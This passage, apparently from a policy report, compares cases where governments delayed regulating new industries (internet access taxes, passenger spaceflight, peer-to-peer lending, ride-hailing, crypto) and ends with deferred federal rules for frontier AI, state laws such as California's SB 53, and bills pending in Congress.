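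On privacy, the administration wrote that if industry could not protect people's data, "we will reevaluate this policy". It was especially worried about children, and Congress passed a law on children's online privacy in 1998. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed websites and found that only about a fifth of its random sample met its basic privacy standards. It concluded that waiting had failed and asked Congress to legislate, but twenty-five years later Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

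### How a three-year tax pause became permanent

Cox also sponsored the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. For three years from 1 October 1998, it barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that treated online sales worse than sales in shops. Thirteen states that already taxed access could keep doing so. A household paying $50 a month for access where sales tax is 8 per cent saves $48 a year.

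The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) attributes tax-free online shopping, often credited to the Act, to a 1992 Supreme Court ruling. The ruling let a state collect sales tax only from retailers with a physical presence there. The Court reversed it in 2018.

Congress set up a commission to study taxes on online commerce during the pause. It reported in 2000 without the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations. Congress extended the ban to November 2003, then let it lapse for about a year while legislators argued over internet phone calls. In Fox News' *States Have Chance to Tax Internet After Moratorium Expires*, Michael Mazerov of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities warned that phone companies could escape state taxes by moving their calls online.

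Congress's next extension, in late 2004, let states tax internet calls. It also extended the ban to broadband over telephone lines, because some states had been taxing it as a telecommunications service. These changes show some regulatory learning, since Congress adjusted the law to a technology that had changed during the pause.

Congress also ordered the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to study the effects of the ban on internet access taxes. In 2006 the GAO found that access taxes had no statistically significant effect on the spread of broadband. According to The Tax Adviser (2015), there was much debate over whether to extend the ban, make it permanent or let it end. In 2007 Congress extended it for seven years, its longest term yet.

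Five short extensions followed between September 2014 and December 2015, all in government spending laws, and one lasted only 11 days. The permanent ban on taxing internet access came in a law on customs enforcement. The Senate passed it 75 to 20 (The Tax Adviser, 2016), and President Obama signed it on 24 February 2016 (Mondaq, *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent*, 2016). States that still taxed access had to stop by the end of June 2020.

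The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the ban on taxing internet access could cost states and cities up to $6.5 billion a year, assuming all of them would otherwise tax it. The seven states that still taxed access raised $563 million a year. The ban probably brought some people online, but it gave rich and poor households the same tax break, and only about 6 per cent of adults who stayed offline gave the cost of access as their reason.

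By 2016 the industry that Congress had wanted to protect in its infancy included Comcast and AT&T, so the ban on internet access taxes had outlived its original purpose. That looks like lock-in, although lobbying may not have been the main cause. Ending the ban would have added a visible tax to most households' monthly bills, and few legislators would want to be blamed for that.

### Did restraint make American internet companies succeed?

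Thierer, the best-known advocate of "permissionless innovation", argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless those who want to restrict them can show serious harm. On this view, the American measures of the 1990s let companies experiment without asking permission, while Europe chose caution, for example in its 1995 data protection directive. Most of the world's largest internet companies are now American, and very few are European. Thierer has since proposed a similar pause for state AI laws.

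Thierer accepts some precautionary rules and thinks they are most justified when harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. For other risks he prefers flexible tools, such as industry codes and technical standards, backed by lawsuits and enforcement afterwards. Section 230 fits this approach poorly because it barred many of those lawsuits.

Some critics of the argument credit public money for the success of American internet companies. The United States government paid for the research network from which the internet grew, and the Clinton White House acknowledged a government role in financing its early development. But research funding cannot be the whole explanation, because the World Wide Web came from CERN, a publicly funded laboratory in Switzerland, and Europe still produced few large internet companies.

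Market size is a stronger rival explanation for the success of American internet companies. In the late 1990s an American start-up could reach some 270 million people with one language and one currency, while a Dutch one had to translate its service and learn a new set of laws for each new country. China also produced giant internet companies in a huge single market, but its government was lenient with them for years, so its experience fits both explanations. American companies also led the world in software and computer chips before 1996, when Congress had not yet passed any of these laws.

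Europe and the United States also had partly similar approaches. In 2000 the European Union barred its members from requiring prior authorisation for online services, and it protected websites from liability for illegal material they did not know they were hosting. American officials sometimes intervened, as when the Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1998 over its tactics against a rival web browser.

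Other critics accept that restraint helped companies grow but object that measuring success by growth leaves out the costs to privacy and competition. Officials often acted late on competition. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and did not sue to undo the purchase until 2020. In November 2025 a judge ruled against the FTC, partly because apps such as TikTok now competed with Facebook's parent company. The FTC had the power to act all along, so the delay came from lenient enforcement, not from the laws of the 1990s.

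To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare services or places that had similar markets and access to research but faced different rules. Section 230 allows one such comparison because it does not protect sites from intellectual property claims. It shielded restaurant review sites from libel suits, their main legal risk, but left music-sharing sites exposed to copyright suits. If the shield drove growth, investment after 1996 should have risen more in services like review sites. Canada allows another comparison because it had similar consumers and easy access to American investors but no such shield for many years, though researchers would have to adjust for its smaller population.

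Some states kept their access taxes, which allowed a test of one part of the policy, and the GAO found no clear effect. That result concerns a tax of a few per cent and is little evidence about the effects of liability. Section 230 probably helped services built on users' posts, because a site with millions of posts a day could not have checked them all for libel. The evidence that restraint explains American success online in general is much weaker.

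### The learning period for spaceflight

In 2004 SpaceShipOne made the first privately operated crewed spaceflight, and companies began planning trips for tourists. That December Congress gave the FAA power to regulate the safety of people on board, but barred it from using most of that power for eight years, which became known as the learning period.

The FAA can still make rules to protect people on the ground. To protect those on board, the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* lets it restrict a design feature or operating practice only if that feature or practice has caused a serious or fatal injury on a commercial flight, or has contributed to an unplanned event that carried a high risk of one. The agency must describe the incident when it issues the rule. If its engineers distrust a type of hatch seal, the agency cannot ban it until it fails in flight and kills or seriously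 injures someone, or creates a high risk of doing so. That failure would not allow the agency to ban other parts its engineers distrust.

Some rules for the public's safety also protect people on board. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, operators must train their crews, provide life support and fire suppression, and successfully test the vehicle in flight before they carry passengers.

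The amendment notes in the U.S. Code record each change to the end date.

| Law passed | End of the learning period |
|---|---|
| December 2004 | December 2012 |
| February 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
| September 2015 | 1 April 2016 |
| November 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| September 2023 | 1 January 2024 |
| December 2023 | 9 March 2024 |
| March 2024 | 11 May 2024 |
| May 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

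The FAA learned very little in the first eight years of the learning period because American companies flew nobody into space. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), no commercial mission followed SpaceShipOne's flights until 2018. The GAO counted one flight with people on board in 2020, 11 in 2021 and 12 in 2023. A learning period that ended after a set number of flights would have tracked the industry's progress better than one that ended on a set date.

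### What passengers must be told

Passengers get information in place of safety rules, through a consent procedure that the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) put into effect. Before taking a passenger's money, the operator must state in writing that the United States government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must also describe the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, and give the safety record of its own vehicle and of others that have carried people. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions and must sign a consent form. They also waive claims against the other parties if they are hurt, so ordinary lawsuits offer them little protection.

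Consent works best when the risks are well known, and those of commercial spaceflight are not. The Congressional Research Service counted 51 commercial flights with people on board by May 2025, of which 36 were suborbital (reaching space without circling the Earth). One of the 36 ended in disaster, a rate of 2.8 per cent, and none of the 15 or so orbital flights did. But a spacecraft that failed on one flight in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of completing 15 flights without a failure, so a passenger can learn very little about the actual danger from this record.

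Government astronauts have more protection because NASA sets conditions as a customer. To carry its crews, a company must show that the estimated chance of its design killing them is at most 1 in 270. A tourist who buys a seat has no comparable power over the company.

### The 2014 accident and the missing standards

On 31 October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a spacecraft Virgin Galactic intended for tourists, broke up over California during a test flight. One pilot died and the other was badly injured. The co-pilot had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early, and the force of the air pushed the tail out of position. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not guarded against a single human error of this kind. Virgin Galactic later added a device to prevent that error.

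This was the only event by May 2025 that met the conditions for an early rule. The FAA did not issue one, and the investigators did not recommend one. That was reasonable for the tail, because the only company using it had already fixed the problem. The broader lesson, that designers should plan for pilots' mistakes, applied to every company. But the FAA could not turn it into a general duty to protect people on board, because the law lets it restrict only the particular feature or practice involved. In November 2015 Congress extended the learning period by more than seven years.

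Congress also told the FAA to help companies write voluntary standards, which were supposed to inform later rules. The FAA reported in 2023 that the standards were "not as advanced as expected", and suggested that the lack of regulation might be one reason. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that Congress had required the FAA to commission, found no sign that the moratorium had supported their development. Companies feared that sharing safety data would help their competitors, and their vehicles differed so much that one standard rarely suited them all. An industry committee replied in April 2025 that the pace of progress matched an industry that had grown little and was still learning.

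### What happens when a pause ends

States could tax internet access as soon as the ban lapsed, so every deadline pressured Congress to renew it. When the spaceflight ban ends, the FAA will gain only permission to propose rules. In 2023 it estimated that it would need about five years to go from first consulting industry to issuing a final rule. If it begins again in 2028, rules might not cover passengers until the early 2030s.

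The law already lets the FAA discuss possible rules with companies during the pause. Congress could let it publish drafts too, so that rules are ready when the pause ends. Congress could also have a basic set of rules take effect automatically unless it votes for another delay. Companies would then have to persuade Congress to vote for a delay, whereas now they benefit if it does nothing.

There is no agreed way to tell when the industry is ready for regulation. In 2017 the FAA listed indicators of readiness, such as the number of operators and their safety record, but set no thresholds. The FAA's advisory committee of space companies and experts argued that regulation should wait until flights were routine, which "could take decades". SpaceX has warned that early rules could freeze designs that are still improving. RAND and the FAA both wanted the learning period to end, though RAND's support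 depended on the agency getting enough money and staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), a serious accident could also push Congress and the FAA to write rules in a hurry, whether or not anyone was ready.

### Who had to collect information

Congress ordered studies during the internet tax ban, and the GAO's 2006 findings gave it a reason to reconsider, but it was not required to respond to them. The 2004 spaceflight law set an end date for its moratorium but did not require the FAA to report on what the industry was learning. Congress added that requirement in 2015. The resulting reports and RAND's independent review are the main reason outsiders know how slowly the standards developed.

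The December 2024 extension required no new reports. The FAA closed its advisory committee in 2025, and the industry committee disbanded after reporting, so the agency now has no formal body to advise it on human spaceflight. Companies still choose whether to share much of their safety data. New York's taxi regulator avoided this problem by making trip records a condition of the licence. Congress could attach a similar condition to the FAA licence or permit that every commercial crewed launch already needs.

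## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The length of a wait is a poor predictor of how it will end. China left peer-to-peer lenders without tailored rules for eight years and Britain for nine, yet only the Chinese industry collapsed. The table also compares twelve cases on other features. Its last three columns show whether each case meets the tests for lock-in (officials wanted a rule they could no longer impose), crackdown (sudden, severe restriction with little notice) and learning (something observed during the wait changed a later rule).

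| Case | Form of forbearance | Length of the wait | What regulators could see | Powers in reserve | Size when rules came | What triggered the rules | Lock-in | Crackdown | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer lending, China | No specific rules, then weak enforcement | 8 years, then 2 of weak enforcement | Very little | Laws on fraud and deposit-taking; closure | About 2,500 platforms | Platform failures | No | Yes | Late, in rules for other lenders |
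| Peer-to-peer lending, Britain | Light licence | 9 years | Little until 2014 | Withdrawal of the licence | A market led by a few firms | Move to a new regulator | No | No | Some |
| Financial sandbox, Britain | Supervised tests | About 6 months a test | Regular reports from each firm | Licence limits; early closure | Limited numbers of customers | Test results, in one clear case | No | No | Some |
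| Ride-hailing, California | Interim permission, then light permits | 3 years for permits, 9 for drivers' status | Confidential company reports | Permits and fines | A few thousand drivers in 2013, far more in 2019 | Unlicensed entry; a court ruling | Yes | No | Little |
| Ride-hailing, Austin | No fingerprint rule | Until December 2015 | Little company data | City law, which the state could override | Two dominant companies | Council's concern about driver checks | Yes | No | None evident |
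| Ride-hailing, New York | Licences, but no cap or pay floor | 3 years after a failed attempt at a cap | Trip records | Licences for drivers, cars and companies | Largest American market | Low pay, documented by a study | No | No | Yes |
| Ride-hailing, London | Five-year licence | 5 years | Company reports, some of them deficient | Refusal to renew | Over 800,000 people signed Uber's petition | Unreported crimes; Greyball | No | No | Some |
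| Platform companies, China | Lenient enforcement | About a decade | A good deal | Fines, app removals, control of share sales | Hundreds of millions of users | Ant's share sale; Didi's listing | No | Yes | Some |
| Crypto, United States | Guidance and lawsuits | 16 years for stablecoins; exchanges still wait | Little about customers' deposits | Securities and fraud law | Over a trillion dollars of assets | Terra's collapse; a change of government | Partly | No | Little |
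| Crypto, Japan | No rules | 3 years after Mt. Gox failed | Little, then inspections | Suspension orders, from 2017 | One exchange repaid 260,000 customers in 2018 | Mt. Gox; money-laundering concerns | No | No | Yes |
| Internet access taxes, United States | Moratorium | 18 years, then permanent | Official studies | None for most states | No new taxes came | None came | Probably | No | Little |
| Passenger spaceflight, United States | Moratorium | 23 years by 2028 | Voluntary company data | Rules after a serious incident | 51 flights by May 2025, still no general rules | None came | Unclear | No | Little |

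Several entries are judgement calls. Crypto executives might call the SEC's 2023 lawsuits a crackdown, but the agency had warned the industry for years, and Coinbase and Kraken stayed open after it sued them. Spaceflight is unclear because Congress barred the rules before the industry had real political strength, so the industry's growth cannot have made the rules infeasible.

### Selection bias and missing controls

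These cases are famous partly because they went wrong. Suppose governments hold back from regulating 100 new industries, and 10 of the waits end badly. If scholars write about eight of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, a reader will find 17 cases and conclude that almost half of all waits end badly, when the true figure is one in ten. Harmless cases attract few historians. Exchange-traded funds, for example, spent more than 25 years under individual exemptions, and Robertson finds little social downside in the ordinary kind.

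The opposite error, regulating too early, is harder to detect because it can stop companies from ever starting, which leaves no failures to record. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from a European research centre, warns that overly prescriptive rules can lock in existing technologies and business models, especially where newcomers do most of the innovating. A list of governments that waited cannot show how often waiting avoided these harms, because it leaves out the governments that acted early.

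These cases also rarely have a control group. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* notes that regulations seldom change on their own and that their effects may take years to appear. China tightened its rules on online lenders while also restricting risky credit more broadly, American crypto policy changed with an election, and ride-hailing spread along with smartphones. Laboratory experiments can hold such factors constant. In *Timing of Environmental Regulation and the Adoption of Low-Pollution Technologies*, Vidal-Melia, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues compared regulators that committed to a policy in advance with regulators that adjusted it after firms had chosen their technology. But participants in such experiments can't put political pressure on regulators by funding election campaigns or threatening to leave a city.

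The cases also influenced one another. The Chinese government dealt with both the lenders and the platform companies, and the lenders' collapse made officials nervous about Ant. Twelve linked cases are not enough to prove a general rule, though a clear exception among them can show that a rule is too simple.

### Do rules follow scandals or studies?

Nine of the cases outside the sandbox and the two moratoria led to rules in some form. A scandal or collapse helped bring about the rules in four of them: Chinese lending, London's ride-hailing and crypto in both countries. Britain regulated its lenders when it moved them to a new regulator. New York based its pay floor on a study, although the city had been trying to limit Uber since 2015. Some disasters led to no general rule. Congress extended the spaceflight moratorium a year after a pilot died, and it still has not created a licence for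 crypto exchanges four years after FTX failed.

Scandal matters more in longer histories of finance. Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* covers three centuries of English and American securities law and finds that most major rules followed a crash. New technology made little difference, and neither the telegraph nor the telephone led to a burst of regulation. While prices rise, too many people are making money and oppose restrictions, but much of that opposition disappears when prices fall. Banner calls the link between crashes and regulation a trend with exceptions in both directions.

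A statistical test gives qualified support to the idea that scandals lead to regulation. Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2018), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, counted 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations in 26 countries between 1800 and 2015. After allowing for the number of past rules, they found that past scandals helped to predict new rules in the sample as a whole and in 14 of the 26 countries individually. The link disappeared after the early 1970s, possibly because scandals and rules became so common that the test could no longer separate them. New rules also predicted later scandals, perhaps because firms moved their misconduct elsewhere or because a clear rule made misconduct easier to identify. The study covers accounting and investor protection, so it is only indirect evidence about new industries.

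Scandal and study often combine to produce regulation. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of a book by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, describes how the European Union passed its main data protection law. The European Commission had presented a draft almost 18 months before Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013, and lobbyists were burying it in amendments. The leaks showed that American intelligence had been getting people's data with the help of technology companies. In March 2014 the European Parliament passed the law with only ten votes against.

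Several of the rules in the table grew out of work that began before a crisis. China's central bank was drafting capital rules for companies like Ant two years before the government halted Ant's share sale. An American presidential working group recommended strict supervision of stablecoins six months before Terra collapsed. This earlier work provided much of the rules' content, while the crisis created political support for them or determined when they were adopted. A government that has not prepared in this way must write its rules during the panic.

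Culpepper and Lee also suggest why the collapse of FTX did not lead to a similar law. In a survey soon afterwards, 31 per cent of Democrats but only 14 per cent of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. Voters who already hold firm views on an industry tend to interpret its scandals to fit those views. This may favour acting early, while most people have no fixed opinion. However, a survey of voters cannot show why particular senators opposed a bill.

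### Do reporting duties and staff produce learning?

New York required reports and had people to read them, and it is the table's best example of learning. China's banking regulator had neither a reporting requirement nor people to read reports while lending platforms multiplied. California is the main exception among regulators that demanded data, because it kept the companies' reports confidential for years.

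Governments and researchers can also learn about an industry without any special reporting duty. Japan wrote its rule on offline storage after thieves robbed an exchange and inspectors examined the industry. In China, three university economists used public information to identify the kinds of lending platform most likely to fail. But the economists could not change the rules, and neither could the American auditors who found no clear benefit from the ban on internet access taxes. Congress extended that ban the next year. New York's regulator, by contrast, had the data, the analysts and the power to act on what they found.

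What happens during the wait also matters. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes learning by scaling up a technology from learning by letting time pass while its scale stays fixed. Scaling up may make a dangerous technology impossible to withdraw, while holding it back delays its benefits. Governments that wait while an industry grows usually learn from scaling up, and customers bear the risk. Much of what Chinese regulators learned came from savers' losses. In American spaceflight, almost nobody flew for the first fourteen years, so regulators had little to observe.

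*Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (Paech and Cohen, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, is the most direct attempt to draw general lessons from finance. Paech and Cohen use case studies from the 2008 financial crisis and the later growth of digital finance to identify six difficulties for regulators. For example, firms know more than their supervisors, and the timing of intervention can set an industry on a path that is hard to leave. They conclude that governing digital industries will take resources on the scale of the reforms that followed 2008.

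Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* illustrates the argument with shadow banks, which did the work of banks outside normal banking supervision. Before the financial crisis they had grown to some $60 trillion, almost entirely out of regulators' sight. "You cannot act on a risk you cannot see," Paech writes, so governments should impose reporting duties before trouble starts. Regulators should also judge firms by what they do instead of what they call themselves. On that principle, regulators would have questioned the capital of a Chinese platform that guaranteed savers' money, even though it had registered as a consultancy.

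Paech adds that regulators should prepare emergency procedures, and contrasts the improvised response to Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Japan's order to FTX Japan fits this advice, because the regulator already had the power and the contacts to act within hours. But the OECD paper has its own selection problem. It starts from an industry that suffered a catastrophe, so it cannot show how many other industries would have justified the same expense. Paech also concedes that financial supervisors could agree on stability as a goal, whereas governments disagree about what digital regulation is for.

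### Does lock-in need satisfied users and a political route?

Companies escaped rules most clearly where they could get them overturned, through a public vote in California and the state legislature in Texas. Satisfied users mattered less than one might expect. A majority of Austin's voters rejected the companies' proposal, but the state overrode the city. In London, Uber had hundreds of thousands of petition signatures, but a licensing authority and then a court decided the matter. Ant and Alibaba had far more customers than Uber had in either city, but those customers could not vote out the officials who imposed the new rules.

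Spaceflight is an exception because Congress has extended its moratorium eight times even though the industry has very few customers. Its companies needed access to legislators more than popularity. Users do help when their support can affect a decision, as in the vote on Proposition 22 or, without any campaign, in the ban on internet access taxes.

American procedure gives companies extra time to find such a route. Wansley (2016) explains in *Regulation of Emerging Risks* that a federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule, answer comments on it, estimate its costs and benefits, and defend it in court. An agency that knows little about a new product may fail at any of these steps, so it waits for better evidence. Meanwhile companies organise and customers form habits. Wansley proposes letting agencies temporarily limit a risky technology while they run experiments on it. This moratorium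 would apply to the technology instead of the rules, and would end after the experiments unless the agency began writing a rule.

Wansley admits that only examples can support this account, and that experiments may be impractical or unethical for catastrophic risks. The e-cigarette example has since weakened. Wansley feared that they had become too popular to restrict, but the Food and Drug Administration brought them under its tobacco rules in May 2016, two months after the article appeared.

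Companies can also deliberately make themselves harder to regulate. Bocconi's *When to Step in* summarises a study by Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren of when regulators should approve an activity beforehand and when they should correct it afterwards. A company that expects later scrutiny may behave better, but it may also abandon a useful project for fear that a regulator will reverse it. It may instead raise the cost of reversal, for example by quickly combining its systems with those of a company it has bought. Uber's subsidised fares had a similar effect. The study favours approval beforehand where uncertainty and reversal costs are both high.

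A long wait also lets an industry argue that enforcement is unfair. Robertson reports that crypto's defenders object to strict enforcement after the industry spent 15 years in a grey area. Robertson thinks the SEC had the better legal argument, but exchanges would have found it much harder to object if the agency had acted when they first appeared.

### Does a crackdown need a powerful state?

Both full crackdowns in the table happened in China, where regulators could close an industry or keep an app out of stores for 18 months without much interference from courts. Elsewhere, courts slowed regulators down. Uber kept operating in London during its appeals, and a California court suspended the order to treat drivers as employees.

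The closest American parallel is the SEC's 2008 order to the lender Prosper, after which only two platforms still sold to ordinary investors. Because far fewer people had money in such loans than in China's platforms a decade later, even a state with strong courts and lobbyists could stop a young industry abruptly.

Weak everyday supervision may matter as much as the power to stop a business. China's banking and antitrust regulators both had very few staff for the industries they oversaw. An agency that cannot correct firms one at a time may decide that all it can do is close the industry. The sandbox offers some support for this, since case officers could adjust each test as it ran. But both crackdowns happened in China, so the table cannot separate the effect of thin staffing from the effects of other conditions there.

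### Three near-comparisons

Peer-to-peer lending comes closest to a test of what waiting does, because the industry started in Britain and China within about two years of each other and both countries waited about as long to regulate it. Britain was not especially quick once it began to regulate. The Financial Conduct Authority published its proposals in October 2013 and planned to bring in the rules the following April (Renton, 2013, *New UK Regulation Provides a Best Practices Template for P2P Lenders*). Three years into the new regime, the regulator had authorised only a small proportion of platforms and already wanted new rules (Roche-Saunders, *Regulation and the speed of change*).

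China also had a registration backlog and changing requirements, so these alone cannot explain the collapse of its platforms. Chinese platforms promised savers their money back, and their lending grew about ninefold between 2013 and 2015, so any rule that took two years to write would have applied to a very different industry from the one regulators had studied. British platforms mostly left the risk with lenders, who therefore had less reason to rush to withdraw their money. The comparison supports checking early what a company owes its customers, though China also differed in its low bank interest rates and its savers' faith in a state rescue.

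Japan and the United States responded differently to the failure of a crypto exchange. Japan created a licence three years after Mt. Gox failed, when few voters had an opinion about bitcoin. By the time FTX collapsed, the American industry was much larger, was funding election campaigns and divided the two parties. The difference could reflect either timing or political systems, since Japan's ruling party could pass a law through parliament, while a bill needed 60 votes in the US Senate. Comparing the two halves of FTX gives stronger evidence that licensing protected customers than comparing the two countries gives about why Japan adopted it.

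New York and Austin faced the same companies in the same decade, and New York succeeded in regulating them despite weaker public support. Its mayor gave way to Uber's supporters in 2015, while Austin's voters backed their council in 2016, yet New York eventually got its rules. New York had both a valuable market and freedom from state interference, and Houston helps to separate these two advantages. Uber accepted fingerprint checks in Houston while boycotting Austin over the same requirement, which suggests that a bigger market can persuade a company to stay. The Texas law of 2017 then replaced both Texas cities' rules.

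## Rules deferred for frontier AI since 2023

Texas overrode Austin's fingerprint rule in 2017. Since 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have wanted to override state AI laws too, with little success so far. In early December 2026, the United States still had no federal safety law for frontier AI, though California had a state one. Other governments had also deferred some rules and adopted others.

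| Government | Binding rules | Voluntary arrangements | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | General law, such as consumer protection; state laws on frontier AI | Early access to new models for the government; the White House Accord | Federal safety standards and compulsory testing |
| European Union | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | A code of practice that helps companies show they comply | Duties for high-risk uses, some until 2028 |
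| Britain | General law and the rules of existing regulators | Model testing by the AI Security Institute | The AI bill promised in 2024 |
| China | Security assessments and registration for public AI services; labels on AI-made content | Safety commitments by leading developers | A general AI law |

### Federal promises in place of federal rules

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration that they would test new models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks, but the commitments carried no penalties. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of the year, and Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

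Biden went further in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers to report their plans and safety tests for the largest new models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any known model had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. No federal reporting requirement has replaced it.

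The Trump administration returned to early review in 2026, on a voluntary basis. On 2 June the president signed an order telling agencies to design a framework under which companies could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a cybersecurity measure. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's client note, suggests that the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight.

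### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it independently, and a board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

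The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so in form the accord is a deliberate wait. The vice president's remarks that day suggested a longer wait. He praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

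The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, ran the SEC during the first boom in token sales. According to Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

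These promises are more specific than those of 2023 and easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the group is smaller, and Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, are not among the six. The companies will also choose their own auditors and write their own minimum standards. A government can enforce such promises only indirectly, for instance if the FTC treats a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

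### The campaign against state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Thierer and other supporters compared such a pause to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. They argued that a young industry needed a national market and that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most.

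The argument about a national market has some force, since a company trains a model once and sells it in every state. But the comparison with internet taxes is weak, because the 1998 law let states that already taxed internet access continue, while the AI clause would have suspended laws that states had already passed. Preventing a state from acting against a dangerous product may also lead to people being hurt, whereas a three-year tax pause loses it some revenue. Opponents could also point out that Congress kept extending the tax pause until it became permanent. The Senate removed the AI clause on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

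After another attempt failed in Congress late that year, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal funding. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected the order to face legal hurdles. In March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress take a unified federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

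Proposals in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws have become narrower over time. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, but not state laws on model use. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

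The same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the bill limited pre-emption of state law to three functions and gave the government an emergency power. Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, still praised it for offering uniform standards across the states, as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. By December, Trahan had revised the bill so that it no longer overrode stronger state laws, and Obernolte was not formally a sponsor.

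### State laws on frontier AI

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to pay for outside audits. Newsom objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were. He asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

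SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, largely followed that advice. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and keep to it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

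New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul got that ban removed in negotiations before signing the bill in December. The final law is close to California's, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027. By June 2026, Illinois also had a frontier safety law, according to Roll Call.

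*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the year after SB 53 passed, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in other states and countries. The federal drafts support this argument, since they use the same basic elements, published frameworks and incident reports.

### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House during the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three proposals now dominate the debate on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them.

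| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main constraint on companies | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |
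| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency powers almost immediately |

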